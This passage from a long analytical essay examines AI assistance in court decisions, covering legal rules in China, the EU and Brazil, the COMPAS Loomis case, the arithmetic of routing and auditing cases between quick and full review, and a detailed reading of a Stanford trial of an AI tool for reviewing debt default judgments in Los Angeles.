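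Under Article 5 of the Chinese opinions, AI may not replace the judge in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes, and its output may serve only as a reference. Users may decline the assistance or stop using it at any time, and the judge remains responsible for the ruling. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the court's president, Zhang Jun, again called for an "assistive" role for AI in a March 2026 report to the national legislature and said that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The Shenzhen Institute of Big Data and its partners apply the same principle to AI agents in their list of barred uses.

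Other parts of the same Chinese opinions, however, give AI a larger role. Article 9 lists clerical tasks that AI should take over, including separating simple cases from complex ones, filing documents and filling in case data. In Europe, software that sorts cases this way is probably high-risk. Article 10 supports software that warns when a ruling deviates from others. In Jiangsu province, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, the high court's platform compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. Judges there may feel the same pressure to conform as judges who receive FaXin's alerts.

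The AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets its human overseers understand its limits, monitor it, "remain aware" of this bias, and disregard or override its output.

Awareness is a modest goal, and a provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning that a judge will soon stop noticing. The provider also has no control over how many cases the court assigns to each judge. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The court has its own duties under Article 26, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it could formally meet these duties and still give those people only four minutes per file.

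### Do the parties have to know?

In the EU, what the law allows depends on how the system is classified. Under Article 26, organisations that use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people they are using it. Article 86, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear account of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

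Neither duty applies to an exempt sorter, so a tenant whose case went to the quick track because of a label may never learn that the label existed. The provider's own assessment of whether its system is exempt therefore also affects what the parties find out. Even with a high-risk sorter, a court might argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 because the judge based the decision on the file, not on the sorter's output.

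Under Brazil's resolution, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. This protects against systematic faults better than it protects an individual litigant, who may not know that AI was used.

Chinese guidance focuses on the system as a whole. Article 6 of the opinions requires developers and courts to open the system to testing and review and to label its functions and limits in understandable terms, but it does not require a notice to the parties in each case. At least one court holds lawyers to a stricter standard. In 2025 the maritime court in Xiamen required them to disclose their AI use fully, and it then issued trial guidelines for litigants.

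UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals recommend openness, auditing and human oversight. They are useful for a court writing its own policy, but they are not binding, so a litigant could not win an appeal just by showing a breach.

### Contesting a score that nobody can inspect

In the Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis knew the risk scores a program had given him but could not examine how it calculated them. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after the state had linked him to a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

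Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The company treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could check the facts that went into the score but not how the program weighed them. He also objected that the score described groups of offenders instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score may not be the determining factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must warn judges about the scores' limits, including the secret formula, the reliance on group data, and studies suggesting that the program may rate a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.

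The ruling gives a defendant some protection, but less than it appears to. A sentencing judge almost always has other reasons to cite, such as the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, and can honestly list them without knowing how much the score contributed. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which may be true, but Loomis had no way to test it.

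Contesting how a sorter routed a case is even harder, because an appeal challenges a ruling, and sending a case to the quick track produces no separate ruling with reasons. The losing party can argue that the judge missed a defect, but must first find the defect, and in an unanswered debt claim nobody found it.

### Why "the judge decides" is hard to verify

All of these rules depend on the judge making the decision. A legislature can easily require that, but it is much harder to show that it happened. In Spain, for instance, the judge must validate and sign the draft, but the signature looks the same whether the judge spent an hour comparing the draft with the file or half a minute scrolling through it. Even an unchanged draft proves little, since a careful judge may leave a good draft as it is.

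The AI Act partly avoids the difficulty by classifying systems according to their task. An outsider can check whether software produces a subject label or a draft ruling more easily than whether a judge thought hard about the output, so duties based on the software's task are easier to enforce. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission also comes close to defining a real review when it explains the exception for software that detects patterns in past decisions. It says human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and consider the evidence behind the original assessment together with the machine's result. It sets no minimum time and does not say what record would prove that such a review happened.

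Records can at least reveal the worst failures of review. Brazil's automatic register shows which rulings had help from generative AI, and the Shenzhen list forbids anyone to bypass or disable audit trails. If a court also logs when a judge opens a file and signs the ruling, an auditor can find drafts signed 20 seconds after they were opened. The log won't show whether a judge who kept a file open for ten minutes was reading it, so a court that wants to know has to set up the review and test it.

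## Drawing the line between quick and full review, and auditing it

A court with a quick track and a full track has to decide how suspicious a case must look before someone reads it thoroughly. In most systems, this threshold is one number in the software's settings. It affects both how much time the court spends on review and how many defective cases it misses. The court can easily see the time spent, but it won't find the missed cases unless it checks for them.

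### From a score to a track

A typical sorter gives each case a score, say between 0 and 1, that should rise with the chance that the case needs full review. The court then picks a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2, a debt claim that scores 0.35 goes to the full track and one that scores 0.08 goes to the quick track. If the court lowers the cut-off to 0.05, both go to the full track, even though their scores haven't changed. A lower cut-off catches more defective cases but takes up more of the judge's time.

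Computer scientists study this problem as selective prediction, in which a model answers when its confidence is high and otherwise abstains. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is its average error on those cases. For a court, coverage would be the share of cases given quick review, and risk would be the share of those that needed full review.

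A textbook model abstains only when it is unsure, but a court's sorter should also flag any claim it rates as almost certainly defective, because someone should read the file before the court refuses it.

Research on learning to defer also considers how well the human would decide. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes systems that either make a prediction themselves or delegate the decision to a human expert. Whether delegating helps depends on how much better the expert would do. If reading a case for 30 minutes instead of four would not improve the decision, sending it to full review wastes 26 minutes.

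### The arithmetic of two tracks

Four quantities describe how well the two tracks work together:

- *p* is the share of cases that need full review.
- *s* is the share of those cases that the sorter flags (its recall).
- *f* is the false-flag rate, the share of sound cases that the sorter flags anyway.
- *c* is the chance that quick review catches a defect the sorter missed.

Let *N* be the number of cases and *r* the chance that full review catches a defect. Then:

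Share of cases on the full track: *q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Total review time = *N* × [*q* × time for full review + (1 − *q*) × time for quick review]

Uncaught cases = *N* × *p* × [*s* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)]

In an example with invented numbers, a court receives 10,000 cases, of which 400 (4%) need full review. The sorter flags 85% of those, so it catches 340 and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,600, or 960 cases. In total, 1,300 cases go to the full track and 8,700 to the quick track. The full track takes 650 hours at 30 minutes per case, and the quick track takes 580 hours at four minutes per case. Together they take 1,230 hours. Giving every case ten minutes would take 1,667 hours, so the sorter saves 437 hours.

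Suppose full review catches 95% of defects. Then 17 of the 340 defective cases the sorter flagged still get through. If quick review catches 30% of the 60 defective cases the sorter missed, another 42 get through, for a total of 59. If it catches only 5%, the total is 74. If a uniform ten-minute review would catch half of all defects, it would let 200 through, so the court with the sorter would be both faster and more accurate.

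That result depends heavily on *s*. If the sorter flags only half of the defective cases and quick review catches 5%, 200 defective cases get through, the same number as with no sorter. But total review time falls to 1,169 hours, because the worse sorter sends fewer cases to full review. A court that measured only review time would conclude that the sorter had improved.

The comparison also depends on how well uniform review works. If a ten-minute review caught 70% of defects, the sorter would have to flag more than 72% of defective cases to do better.

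A value of 5% for *c* may look pessimistic, but the Los Angeles court granted all 92 requests in one of the samples that Worledge and colleagues audited, including six with defects that should have barred judgment. (Six cases are too few to pin the figure down. A review that caught more than a third of such defects could still miss six in a row by bad luck.)

### Where to put the cut-off

The table shows the example at three cut-offs. The values of *s* and *f* are again invented, but the pattern is typical.

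| Cut-off | *s* | *f* | Flagged | Missed | Review hours | Uncaught if *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 3% | 548 | 140 | 904 | 146 |
| Middle | 85% | 10% | 1,300 | 60 | 1,230 | 74 |
| Low | 95% | 25% | 2,780 | 20 | 1,871 | 38 |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle takes 326 more hours and stops 72 more defective cases, or about four and a half hours for each. Lowering it from middle to low takes about 18 hours for each additional defective case stopped, and the court then spends more time than if it had given every case ten minutes. With these review times, the sorter stops saving time once it flags more than 23% of cases.

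The court decides how many hours it would spend to prevent one wrong judgment, and that number determines the cut-off. Suppose it would spend ten hours (600 minutes). Full review takes 26 minutes longer than quick review, and if *c* is 5%, it raises the chance of catching a defect by 90 percentage points. Full review is then worthwhile for any case whose chance of a defect is above 26 ÷ (0.9 × 600), or about 5%. This is a version of Chow's rule, the classic result in the field, under which a model should abstain when the expected loss from answering is too high. It works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5 in 100 cases with a score of 5% are defective.

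*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three approaches. One is to assign a penalty to each error. A court could instead fix the error rate it will tolerate on the quick track and send as many cases there as that allows. Or it could fix the share of cases on each track and aim for the fewest errors. I suspect most courts will end up with the third approach by default, without setting a limit on missed cases, because they have a certain number of attorneys and will adjust the cut-off until those attorneys can handle the full reviews.

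Staff limits also affect the quality of full review. If the court has 650 hours for its full track and switches to the low cut-off, each of the 2,780 flagged cases gets 14 minutes instead of 30, and the court shouldn't expect reviewers to keep catching 95% of defects. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this by letting human accuracy vary with accumulated workload and setting upper and lower limits on the work a person receives. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* similarly treats the burden of sending a case to an expert as dependent on the queue. In a court, this could mean raising the cut-off in a busy week, though two identical claims might then get different treatment because they arrived in different weeks. A court that values consistency may prefer to keep the cut-off fixed and let the queue grow.

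### Why missed cases stay hidden

When a sound case is flagged by mistake, a reviewer spends half an hour on the file and finds nothing wrong. But a defective case that isn't flagged goes to quick review, where people check least. If the quick review also misses the defect, the court enters judgment, and the case looks like the thousands of sound ones in its records. An appeal is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because people who never answered the lawsuit rarely file one.

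The court therefore can't work out *s* from its ordinary records, however carefully it keeps them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any system that filters items before people review them. Two courts could have identical flagged cases, while every case on the quick track is sound in one court and defective in the other. Reviewers who look only at flagged cases would find the same things in both, so nobody could use their findings to tell the courts apart.

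Bail decisions raise a related difficulty, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the machine's recommendation. A court with a sorter can use randomness more directly, by giving full review to a random sample of the cases the sorter would have left on the quick track.

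### Auditing the quick track

A court can draw *n* quick-track cases at random and review them in full. If the true rate of missed cases is *x*, the chance of finding no defects is (1 − *x*) to the power *n*. That chance drops below 5% once *x* exceeds about 3/*n*, so a court that finds no defects can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not prove a treatment safe, and advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

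By the exact calculation, a court needs 299 clean audits to get the limit down to 1%, and 598 to get it down to 0.5%. Defects are rare, so even a low rate in the quick track can mean that the sorter misses a large share of them. In the example, 1% of the quick track is 87 cases. If the sorter missed that many and correctly flagged 340, it would be catching only about 80% of the defects.

An audit can also find no defective cases by luck. The true rate in the example is 60 in 8,700, or 0.7%, so an audit of 300 cases would find two defective cases on average, and none about one time in eight. If it found two, the upper limit would rise to about 2.1%, or some 180 missed cases. An audit of this size therefore gives only a rough estimate, but it is much better at detecting a bad sorter. If *s* were 50%, the audit would find nearly seven defective cases on average, and none only about once in a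 thousand times.

The 300 audits take 130 extra hours, because each case gets 30 minutes instead of four. That is almost a third of the time the sorter saved, and roughly 1,000 audits would use up all of it. Without audits, the court doesn't know whether it saved that time by skipping unnecessary work or by missing defects, though it might still think 130 hours is too much.

Lawyers have dealt with the same problem in discovery, where software picks out the relevant documents from large collections. They sample the unreviewed documents to estimate "elusion", the proportion that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) recounts that a sample of 2,399 gives 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation" on that number. For the court in the example, 2,399 audits would take over 1,000 extra hours, and a margin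 of two points is not much use for a rate below 1%.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that even samples of this size give only a coarse estimate of recall. It also warns about auditors who know or can guess how someone coded a document earlier, and compares them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's cues. A court can keep auditors from knowing the sorter's decision by mixing the audit cases, unmarked, into the full-track queue. The reviewers then receive 1,600 files and can't tell which 300 the sorter had assigned to quick review.

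Auditors also miss some defects. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the court can correct for this by dividing the upper limit by the lowest share of defects the auditors can be relied on to catch. If that share is 95%, a limit of 1% barely changes. If the court saves time with a ten-minute audit that catches half, the limit doubles to 2%.

Defects are most likely in quick-track cases that scored just below the cut-off, so a court may choose to audit more of those. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) explains that prioritised audits of this kind give biased results unless one corrects for the unequal chances of selection. Suppose 1,700 quick-track cases scored near the cut-off and 7,000 scored far below it. The court audits 200 of the near cases and finds four defects, then audits 100 of the others and finds none. Applying the overall rate of four in 300 to the whole track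 would suggest about 116 missed cases, while weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 34. But 100 clean audits among the low scorers can't rule out a defect rate of 3%, which would be 210 cases. The sorter would have made these mistakes with confidence, and a court that concentrates on borderline cases will hardly check for them.

Audits can also help the court choose the cut-off, provided it lists the candidates before looking at the results. Checking ten candidates separately against a 1% limit takes 528 clean audits for each one instead of 299, because testing ten makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If the court uses the defects it finds to repair the sorter, it needs new cases to test the repaired version, because the old ones have become training material.

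Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) already runs a check of this kind. Its software sorts visitor visa applications and approves the eligibility of routine ones, while an officer does the security checks and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that "a certain percentage" of files that the software would approve go to full human review instead, but it gives neither the percentage nor the results of those reviews. It also reports that eligibility assessment on simple files became 87% faster.

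IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says the department keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud. The concern is reasonable, since a debt buyer who knew a court's cut-off could write complaints to stay under it. But New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a system whose influence on outcomes almost nobody outside the department can see. A court could keep its cut-off confidential and still publish how many quick-track cases it audited and how many of those were defective, which would reveal very little to anyone trying to cheat.

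### When the law or the filings change

An audit describes only the cases that came in while it was under way. Afterward, a debt buyer may adopt a new template, or the judges may start to read a requirement more strictly, as several in Los Angeles are considering. Computer scientists call such changes drift.

Suppose a stricter reading means that another 400 of the 10,000 cases need full review. The filings look the same as before, so the sorter treats the 400 like sound cases and flags 10% of them. It still flags 1,300 cases, and review still takes 1,230 hours. But missed cases rise from 60 to 420, and *s* falls from 85% to 47.5%. The court's usual statistics would barely change, while an audit of 300 would find about 14 defective cases.

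Changes in the filings are easier to notice. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method designed to detect signs that a model's performance is deteriorating on new cases, before anyone has established the right answers, and to ignore harmless changes. This monitoring is inexpensive and can run every day. It can't detect a change in the law that doesn't change the filings, so it doesn't replace the audits.

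Sorters that have learned superficial patterns are especially vulnerable to changes in the cases they receive. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) notes that models can accurately predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights from surface features of the facts, and may therefore be right for the wrong reasons. A debt sorter might learn that one company's claims are usually in order. It would sort them accurately until the company bought a batch of badly documented debts, and its confidence scores would not drop when it started making mistakes.

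### When to stop

The court should decide in advance which audit result would make it suspend the quick track. Otherwise somebody will have to argue for suspension when the backlog is growing and people like the new speed.

In the example, the court might suspend the track if an audit of 300 cases finds five or more defective ones. A sorter that catches 85% of defects would trigger a suspension about 6% of the time, and one that catches 50% would trigger it about 81% of the time. Those rates seem reasonable for a single audit, but over audits of twelve batches, the 85% sorter has a better than even chance of at least one false alarm.

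*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) avoids this by fixing the review dates, the tolerated loss and the total chance of a false alarm in advance, then dividing that chance among the dates. If the court accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over twelve audits, each audit gets about 0.4%, and the threshold rises from five defective cases to eight. A single audit would then expose the bad sorter only 37% of the time, though at least one of three consecutive audits would do so about 75% of the time. Larger audits would expose it more often but take more hours.

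A court could also respond in two steps. The method in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* reserves some checks for regular intervals and adds a short burst after a surprising result. After finding five defective cases, a court using this method would audit 300 more cases within days and suspend the track if those also looked bad.

When a court changes its rules, it should take the affected claims off the quick track without waiting for an audit. If the judges adopt a stricter reading on 1 March, those claims should leave the quick track that day and return only after someone has updated the sorter and audited it on new cases. If the sorter fails an audit in April and the previous audit was in January, the court has probably entered wrong judgments in between and will have to go back through the quick-track files from those months to find them.

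## A worked case: unanswered debt claims in Los Angeles

Before testing its AI tool, the Default Assistant, the Stanford team audited debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted default judgment. Worledge and colleagues published the audit and the test together in July 2026, in enough detail to work out which mistakes the tool prevented.

### What the court had been signing

California passed a law on debt buyers in 2013 because so many of them sued with little evidence. As Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California* explains, a debt buyer must hold certain documents before it contacts a consumer, state certain facts in the complaint, and supply business records with a sworn declaration before it gets a default judgment. The Stanford team and the court's staff turned this law and the court's own procedures into seven requirements:

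- The request for judgment asks for no more than the complaint did.
- The complaint includes a contract or statement showing that the defendant agreed to the debt.
- Someone with personal knowledge of the records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- The complaint states the balance at write-off, and the evidence supports it.
- The complaint states the date of the last payment, the evidence supports it, and the debt buyer sued within four years.
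- The complaint gives the debtor's last known address, and the evidence supports it.
- The complaint names every later owner of the debt, and the evidence supports the chain.

Most of these break down into smaller questions, which is why the attorneys have more than a dozen things to check in about four minutes. (Nobody timed them. The team divided the attorneys' weekly hours by the weekly number of requests.)

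The audit covered 188 cases that debt buyers filed in 2023 and 2024. Three law students labelled each case independently, and the majority view on each requirement was treated as the correct answer. In 4% of the cases (seven or eight), the court should have refused judgment, for example because the claim was too old or essential evidence was missing. In another 10%, it should have awarded a lower sum, and in 32% it should have required the plaintiff to amend its papers first.

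With up to 30,000 requests a year, 4% comes to about 1,200 judgments that the court should have refused. This estimate is rough because the sample had so few bad files that the true share could easily be 2% or 8%. The 32% figure is more reliable but less worrying, because a debt buyer that left out an address may still be suing the right person for the right amount.

The labels treated as correct answers are somewhat uncertain. The students who labelled the files had no deadline and took 14 minutes per case, yet they agreed on the last-payment requirement only 88% of the time. The team therefore collected a third opinion on every case.

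### How the assistant reads a file

The assistant goes through the file once for each of the smaller questions, such as whether the sworn evidence supports the date of last payment.

1. A text-recognition service from Microsoft converts the scanned pages into text. It preserves the layout of tables, so an account statement stays readable.
2. The software stores the text page by page, along with a string of numbers that represents what each page is about. It then retrieves the pages closest in meaning to the question, either four or ten of them depending on the requirement.
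3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies out the quotes and tables that it needs to answer the question.
4. Ordinary software looks for each passage in the original file. If it finds the passage, it replaces the model's copy with the exact wording of the file, and if not, it discards the quote.
5. The model receives only the surviving passages and writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation. The reviewer can click on each quote to see the page it came from.

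If the answer to any of the smaller questions is "not satisfied", the whole requirement fails.

The fourth step matters most because language models sometimes invent quotations. An invented quotation can't reach the attorney, because the software would not find it in the file. But the step doesn't help when the assistant fails to retrieve a relevant page. Suppose the complaint gives the last payment as December 2020, while a statement on page 41 shows March 2019. If the second step retrieves the complaint but not page 41, the attorney sees a real quotation that supports a wrong answer. Worledge and colleagues write that such failures were rare, but this describes only the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

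### The trial

The team recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, which it had designed with one of the court's research attorneys. It then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Both groups used the same website, files and list of requirements, but only the group with the assistant saw the recommendations and quotes. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. If time ran out, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied.

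The analysis compares 204 evaluations from each group. (Twelve cases each from 66 students would make 792 reviews in all, and Worledge and colleagues don't explain why they analysed 408.)

Students without the assistant judged about 88% of the requirements correctly, and students with it about 94%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The aided students were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Over seven requirements, this cuts the time per case from roughly 5.8 minutes to 4.3. The aided students also felt slightly more confident, but that difference could be due to chance.

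| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance at write-off | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of owners | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
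| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The differences in accuracy between the two groups of students are statistically significant for the first three requirements. The time savings are significant for every requirement except the chain of owners and the agreement to the debt.

The students' wrong answers fell by nearly half, from about 12% of decisions to about 6%. Describing this as "6% more accurate" makes the improvement look small because the students were already right most of the time. The Pew Charitable Trusts overstate the gains a little when they write that AI-supported review can cut errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those were the largest statistically significant gains on any single requirement in the paper's May version, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The overall results changed little between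 the two versions, although the team dropped 12 cases.

### Which mistakes went away

The published rates are precise enough to convert back into whole cases, both for the defects that students caught and for the sound items that they rejected:

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant | Sound items rejected without | Sound items rejected with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
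| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance at write-off | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of owners | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement and declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

The aided students made 76 fewer mistakes. They wrongly rejected 68 fewer items that were in order and caught eight more defects. Six of those eight came from one requirement, comparing the sum in the request with the sum in the complaint. (Worledge and colleagues attribute that change to one or two cases, but a rise from 61% to 94% of 18 defects is six.) On that requirement, the aided students also wrongly rejected five more sound requests, so their accuracy hardly changed. On addresses, they caught one fewer defect.

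The most serious defects are those that should bar judgment altogether. There were 11 claims with such defects among the 204 evaluations. Students alone rejected eight (73%) and students with the assistant rejected nine (82%), a difference of one claim. Some of the 11 may be the same file, since several students could review one case.

This matters for Los Angeles because the court makes the opposite mistake from the students. On their own, the students were too strict, probably because many of them missed a date somewhere in 55 pages and concluded that it wasn't there. The court hardly ever refuses a request, even when a defect should bar judgment. A tool that mainly stops people from rejecting sound claims would help debt buyers whose papers are in order, but it would not address the court's failure to reject defective claims.

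Worledge and colleagues argue instead that the assistant had little room to improve on the unaided students, because they already rejected so many claims, and that it might help more in a court that misses most defects. This is plausible, since an attorney who now spends four minutes on a file would at least see a flag on a claim that is too old. But the trial can't show whether they are right, because nobody in it reviewed cases the way the court does.

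### People, machine and both together

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did one to three percentage points better than the assistant alone, but Worledge and colleagues do not find these differences statistically significant. On the seventh, matching the request to the complaint, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time, compared with 91% for students using it.

Across all the requirements, the assistant alone averaged about 93% and the aided students about 94%. Most of the improvement in this trial therefore came from the assistant, and the students' four minutes of checking added about one percentage point. The students were new to the work, and an experienced attorney might catch more. Still, a court that wants to defend its human review as a safeguard would want evidence of a larger gain.

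The team also checked for over-reliance on wrong recommendations by comparing the two groups on the items the assistant got wrong. The aided students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but the unaided students, who never saw the wrong recommendations, did slightly better on these items. The gap was only a few cases per requirement, but it appeared across the requirements, so citing the evidence had at best reduced over-reliance, not eliminated it.

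The assistant was wrong in roughly 100 of the 1,428 decisions on requirements. If the aided students corrected more than half of those errors, then fewer than about 50 of their 91 remaining mistakes came from following it. The other 40 or more came from rejecting a correct recommendation. So these students were not simply accepting whatever the assistant recommended. It is unclear whether they would still check so carefully after six months, and Worledge and colleagues say that long use could lead people to rely on the tool even more than they should, or too little.

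### Why this task suits a machine

Finding a date of last payment in a 55-page file takes several minutes, but checking it takes a few seconds once someone has pointed to the page. The assistant saved the most time, 30% to 34%, on the four requirements where a student has to search many pages for one fact. The saving was smaller and uncertain for the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning because the student has to follow the debt from one company to the next. The assistant saved almost no time on the agreement to the debt, where the student knows which document to open.

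An earlier experiment had similar results. Nielsen and colleagues (2024), cited by Worledge and colleagues, had 206 law students work on legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone didn't improve speed or quality.

In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, the California judge Karin Schwartz (2026) explains that default requests also suit AI review because much of the work consists of fixed questions: whether the required document is there, when the plaintiff served it and whether the amounts agree. She wants any such tool to link to the record and show which rule it applied, including when it failed to flag something. She also asks why a judge should be the first to discover an obvious defect, and suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers run a similar check before they file. For the 32%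 of cases that needed amendment, that might take less work than leaving the check to the court.

The advantage is weaker when the assistant finds nothing. If it reports that no declaration supports the stated balance, the attorney has no quote to click on and can either accept the report or search the file by hand. Such a flag saves little time, though it does identify the file to search and what to look for.

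### From students to the court's attorneys

The students had never reviewed a debt case before that day, while the court's attorneys have often reviewed hundreds and know what judges will accept. That experience could make the attorneys better at spotting the assistant's mistakes, or leave less for the assistant to improve. The students' results still have some relevance because the court is considering giving this work to law clerks, who are often recent graduates.

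Time is a bigger difference. The students could spend up to ten minutes on a case, and even those with the assistant averaged slightly more than the four minutes the attorneys have. Under the court's time limit, people without the assistant would probably miss more defects, so the gain in accuracy could be larger. But the gain in speed could shrink or disappear, because both groups would use all the time they had.

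Items left unfinished when time ran out were marked "satisfied." That is usually correct, since most items are in order, so the rule may have inflated the measured accuracy of the slower, unaided students. But it also meant that students who ran out of time missed any defects in the remaining items. Worledge and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Both groups of students also had a list of requirements on the screen and had to answer every item, while the court's standard procedure has no explicit checklist. Checklists can improve accuracy on their own, as a well-known study of surgical teams found. The checklist, together with the extra time, may therefore explain much of why students without AI rejected eight of the 11 barred claims. A court could try a checklist without AI right away. At the unaided students' pace of 5.8 minutes per request, reviewing 30,000 requests a year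 would take about 900 hours more than it does now, which is less than half of one person's job. Because the trial had no group without a checklist, nobody knows how much of the benefit a checklist alone would bring.

The model is easy to replace. The students used GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025. Newer models read documents a good deal better, so a version built today should make fewer mistakes. The team also kept the requirements separate in the software, so the court can change one without rebuilding the rest. A court might still put off changing a rule because somebody would have to reprogram the tool, which Worledge and colleagues call an open problem.

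If the assistant works as well in the court as it did in the trial, cutting a quarter from each four-minute review would save about 520 hours a year. But if the attorneys then enforced every requirement, and the audit is typical, they would send about 9,600 requests back for amendment. Most of those would presumably return, and reviewing each one again at the faster pace would take about 470 hours. The court would get better judgments but save almost no time, which might be worthwhile but is not what people usually expect when they buy software.

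The Superior Court is testing the assistant or close to doing so. *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (Stanford University, August 2026) announced a grant of up to three years to pilot and evaluate the assistant and other tools with the court. *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, the project page of the funder, Stanford Impact Labs, describes the pilot as already running. Neither source reports results. Eviction cases could come next, since about a third of the county's eviction cases in 2023 ended in default judgment, and staff have to check leases and rent ledgers much as they check debt claims.

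### Swapping the defendants' names

The team also tested whether the assistant treats defendants differently by race or gender. For each of 155 cases, the team made eight versions of the file, replacing the defendant's name on every page and changing nothing else. It used names that Americans tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White men or women, then compared the assistant's accuracy across the versions.

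The largest difference, between women's and men's names, was 0.76 percentage points. Finding no significant difference can mean only that a test was too small, so Worledge and colleagues also used an equivalence test to see whether the data could rule out a gap of a given size. They could rule out gaps of more than two points between any of the groups they compared. This was worth checking, though it isn't very surprising that a name has so little influence on whether a date appears on page 12.

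Average accuracy can hide differences in the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes. If it missed defects in files with one group's names and flagged nonexistent defects in files with another's, it could be equally accurate for both while harming only the first group. The test also involved no reviewers. An attorney might check a flag more or less carefully depending on the name next to it, and the team did not test the students for this.

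Addresses and spending patterns, which Worledge and colleagues mention, also go with race. They stayed the same in all eight versions, as did the plaintiffs' choices about whom to sue, which are far from neutral. Debt Collection Lab's *California Debt Collection Lawsuits, Geography, Credit, and Race/Ethnicity* covers Los Angeles and three other counties from 2017 to 2020. People in zip codes that were at least 67% Hispanic had among the fewest debts in collection on their credit reports, yet collectors sued them at more than twice the rate of their White counterparts. Even if the assistant misses the same share of defects in every neighbourhood, people in those zip codes will still get more than their share of the wrong judgments.

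## How a first proposal can steer a judge

In the Los Angeles trial, the assistant's wrong recommendations seem to have misled a few of the students. A proposed number can pull the reviewer's own estimate towards it. A draft can make agreeing less work than disagreeing, and a summary can omit a fact that the judge would have noticed. Judges may also read less carefully when a case is labelled "routine", or when the machine has been right for months.

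These problems need different remedies, so a court should know which one it has. Each leaves different evidence. For decades, psychologists have studied how numbers affect judges.

### Judges and arbitrary numbers

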